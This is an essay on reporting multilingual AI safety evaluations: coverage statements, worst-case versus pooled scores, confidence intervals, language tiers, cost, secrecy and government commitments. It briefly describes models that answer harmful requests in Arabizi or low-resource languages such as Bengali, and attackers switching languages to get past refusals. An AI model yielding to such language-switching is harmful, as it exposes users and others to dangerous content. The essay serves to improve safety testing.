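The easiest improvement is to state which languages a test covers. Yong and colleagues found that half of English-only safety papers never mention English, and they suggest that ACL conferences publish the languages each paper studied. The conferences' submission system already lets authors list these languages but keeps the answers private.

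An evaluation suite may need to report which script it tested as well as which language. Yong and colleagues describe a study in which models that behaved safely in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers to requests in Arabizi, the Arabic that people type in Latin letters. A suite that tests Arabic only in standard script should therefore list its coverage as "Arabic, standard script".

The Frontier Model Forum recommends breaking results down by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm, and by the method used to provoke the answer. It also recommends reporting how much the people scoring the answers disagreed.

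Most makers of multilingual benchmarks already report results by language. Mustafa and Wu scored 27 safety benchmarks on this. Nineteen got full marks, and all seven that got zero test only one language, so they had nothing to break down. The breakdown by language is more likely to be lost later, when a developer or buyer reduces the results to one number.

### Worst-case scores

Yong and colleagues showed what an average can hide by recalculating another team's results for models from 2022 and 2023. The scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

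| Model | Average | Worst case | Weakest language tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

Vicuna scored above 83 in six of the ten languages, and its average of 69.3 doesn't show how unsafe it was in Bengali. The choice of measure also affects which model ranks first, since ChatGPT had the best average but PaLM-2 had the best score in its worst language.

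The table also shows that worst-case scores are fair only when every model is given the same tests. Llama-2 appears to beat ChatGPT on worst-case score, 63.5 to 62.6, but it has no scores for Arabic or Bengali. In the eight languages where both have scores, ChatGPT's worst result was 79.0, far better than Llama-2's. ChatGPT ranks lower because it was tested in the language where it did worst. If buyers compared worst-case scores without checking the languages, a developer could improve its position by leaving out a difficult language.

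### An example

Suppose a suite has 900 prompts in English and 100 in Hindi. A model gives 9 unsafe answers in English (1 percent) and 10 in Hindi (10 percent). Pooling all the prompts gives an unsafe-response rate of

(9 + 10) / 1,000 = 1.9 percent

This figure reflects the mix of languages in the suite. If half of the model's users write in Hindi, and they make harmful requests as often as the English speakers do, the rate across all users is

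0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 percent

The worst-case failure rate is 10 percent, which is the rate that matters if an attacker can choose either language. The pooled rate is also easy to manipulate. If the developer added 9,000 English prompts and the model failed 1 percent of them, the pooled rate would fall to 1.1 percent, even though the model would be no safer.

Now suppose the testers add 50 prompts in Swahili and get no unsafe answers. That sounds better than English, but the evidence is much weaker. Gaikwad, who had the same result with 50 English prompts, calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 7.1 percent. A model with a true rate of 7.1 percent would pass all 50 prompts about one time in forty:

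0.929⁵⁰ = 0.025

With no prompts in Hausa, the results are compatible with any rate in Hausa from 0 to 100 percent.

Gaikwad argues that anyone who releases a benchmark should state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it does and doesn't represent, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the omissions matter. For the invented suite, a short coverage statement might look like this, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

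| Part of the suite | Coverage and result |
|---|---|
| English | 900 prompts, written in English; 9 unsafe answers, 1.0% (0.5–1.9%) |
| Hindi | 100 prompts, translated and checked by native speakers; 10 unsafe answers, 10.0% (5.5–17.4%) |
| Swahili | 50 prompts, machine-translated and unchecked; no unsafe answers (0–7.1%) |
| Other languages the product supports | 27, including Hausa; not tested, rate unknown |
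| Forms of language left out | Mixed Hindi and English; Hindi in Latin letters |
| Harms | AILuminate's twelve categories; nothing on emotional dependence or local political disputes |
| Format | Single requests only; no long conversations |

The row for the 27 other languages is probably the most useful to a buyer, and writing it requires no new testing. It works because the product's own list of supported languages serves as the reference list. The row on harms is less reliable because its author can list only the omissions that somebody has noticed.

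The intervals follow another principle of the Leiden Manifesto, which is to avoid false precision. Hicks and Wouters criticise printing journal impact factors to three decimal places, when such small differences mean nothing. An AI leaderboard makes the same mistake when it ranks a model with 1.9 percent unsafe answers above one with 2.1 percent after testing each on 1,000 prompts.

Coverage statements would also help people who build on a model. Yong and colleagues cite Llama 3, for which Meta reported red-teaming results in eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers later adapted the model to Indonesian, which Meta's safety evaluation hadn't covered. Yong and colleagues want developers to issue a disclaimer for any language in which they did no safety training, so that its speakers know the risk.

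Nobody has shown that coverage statements would make deployed systems safer. Mustafa and Wu consider reporting coverage as important as reporting scores, but they acknowledge that they drew their recommendations from patterns in existing benchmarks. A buyer may also skip the statement and look only at the headline score. The number of untested languages would be harder to miss if it appeared next to that score.

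### Choosing languages in tiers

No developer can test 7,000 languages thoroughly, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers for tests of weapons and hacking risks. The first tier would get full testing and the second would get basic testing. The third, for low-resource languages, would get a minimum safety standard and some targeted research. Developers would choose languages for the first tier based on number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and the availability of resources.

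The last of these criteria, availability of resources, could preserve the present gaps. A language with many datasets and trained annotators is easier to test, so it would tend to enter the first tier and attract more datasets. Journals outside Web of Science have a similar problem, because they need citations from indexed journals to get in. Availability has to affect the order in which developers add languages, because they need people who can write the tests. But if a language ranks high on speakers and risk and low on resources, developers have a reason to fund the missing resources.

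The Forum doesn't say how many languages belong in each tier or what the minimum standard should be. A developer could require 300 checked prompts before calling a language tested, and label any smaller test a pilot. A model that gives unsafe answers to 1 percent of requests would have only about a one in twenty chance of answering 300 prompts without a failure.

It would also help to draw a few third-tier languages at random. A developer who chooses every language by size or convenience learns nothing about how common failures are among the rest. Suppose a model behaves badly in a fifth of the languages it understands. Ten languages drawn at random would include at least one of these about 89 percent of the time:

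1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Drawing new languages for each model would make it harder for developers to prepare for only the ones they expect.

A suite that sorts languages into tiers still has to choose which subjects to test in each language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, use the example of tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West. An English health test translated into an Indian language might miss the questions that Indian users ask about the disease. They prefer the approach behind Samiksha, an Indian evaluation suite whose builders worked with community health workers to learn which terms people use and how long they want answers to be.

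### Cost and scarce experts

Adapting 300 prompts into each of fifty languages would cost between $50,000 and $140,000 at the rates professionals received for adapting RTP-LX, not including the cost of checking the judge in each language. That is a lot for a university group but little for a leading AI company. Tests written from scratch by native speakers cost more, so cost is a better argument against requiring such tests in every language than against testing at all.

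A rough check can take much less work. Gaikwad's test in six languages took about two hours on one consumer machine. Such a check can show that a language needs attention, but it can't rule out problems, because the samples are small and no native speaker has read the answers.

For tests on weapons and hacking, the shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle than money. Testers can reduce the need for experts by checking whether a model refuses separately from whether its answers would be useful to an attacker. Anyone who speaks the language can recognise a refusal, but only a specialist can judge usefulness. Developers could therefore test refusals in many languages and usefulness in a few.

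The Frontier Model Forum suggests that national AI safety institutes bring together native-speaking experts and give them secure places to work. This would suit Japanese or Korean but do less for most African languages, because few African countries besides Kenya have an institute.

### Secrecy

Attackers could use results published by language to choose which language to try. If a system card reported that a model refused weapons requests 99 percent of the time in English and 60 percent in Zulu, some readers would try Zulu. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers avoid a single overall score, but for public disclosure it proposes openness about methods and "aggregate results", with dangerous test items kept private.

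Secrecy offers less protection against ordinary chatbot misuse, because anyone with a translation program can try twenty languages in an afternoon. Secrecy makes more sense for tests of weapons knowledge, where checking the answers takes skill. For those tests, a developer could publish the languages and the number of prompts in each, and give the failure rates only to regulators and safety institutes. The public would at least know whether the developer had tested in languages other than English.

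The Forum also proposes a standard datasheet for such tests. It would record the attack the testers had in mind, what a person could achieve without the model, the cultural assumptions behind the test, and the restrictions on handling it. Outsiders couldn't check the test items, but they could see whether a test for Korean speakers had used a Korean baseline.

### Noisy results

Breaking results into many small groups produces false alarms, and a worst-case score picks out the most extreme one. Suppose a model's true unsafe-response rate is 4 percent in each of 20 languages, and testers use 50 independent prompts in each. At least one language will show a rate of 10 percent or more by chance about 63 percent of the time. A newspaper could then report that the model was dangerous in Tamil, for example, even though it was no worse there than in English.

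An evaluation suite should use new prompts to retest the language that appears worst before drawing conclusions about it. If the model fails 4 percent of 500 new Tamil prompts, the first result was probably luck. Averaging the languages together would remove most of the noise, but it would also have hidden Vicuna's failure in Bengali, which was far too large to be noise in a test of reasonable size.

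### Breadth and depth

Adding languages to a benchmark can take effort away from understanding each one, and the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu scored show this trade-off. BengaliMoralBench, which Bengali speakers wrote, covers only one language but scored 6 out of 6 for cultural grounding. CultureGuard has 386,000 samples in nine languages but scored 1 out of 6. Its makers used a model to adapt English data, then machine-translated the result.

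A suite can combine the two approaches by giving the same short test in every language it covers and a longer native-authored test in a few. The coverage statement has to list the two kinds of test separately, or readers may assume every language had the longer one.

Rewarding developers for the number of languages they cover would encourage thin tests. Hicks and Wouters report that when Australia funded universities partly by their number of papers, at about A$800 per paper, researchers published more, but in less-cited journals. This suggested that quality had fallen, though other researchers later disputed this. A developer rewarded per language could likewise translate 20 prompts into 100 languages and announce that it had tested them all. Publishing the number of prompts and who checked them would make such thin testing much easier to spot.

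### What governments ask for

At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading AI companies made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the second of which concerns multilingual testing. The companies promised to work with governments and local groups to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages and cultures, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the companies, along with Indian firms such as Sarvam AI.

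The commitments are voluntary, and companies can choose their own tools and methods. As announced, the commitments include no deadline or required number of languages. A company could keep its promise by helping to build one Hindi dataset, without reporting a safety score in Hindi. Seven months after the announcement, OpenAI described the main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra without naming any languages, which the commitment allows because it requires little of a system card.

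Bhatia and colleagues call the promise a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to allow testing by independent evaluators they didn't choose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) that any commitments at all were a good sign and that he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

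The first part of the commitments could also help measure coverage. Companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, mainly so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. If they included the languages people write in, outsiders could calculate a figure like the 5.5 percent in the example and see which widely used languages had no tests.

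The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, but it doesn't list languages to test. It does call for evaluations that match a model's expected use and the methods realistic attackers would use. A regulator could reasonably take this to include the languages users and attackers write in. A developer that had tested for all four systemic risks only in English could reply that the code never mentions a second language, and the EU's AI Office would have to decide who was right.
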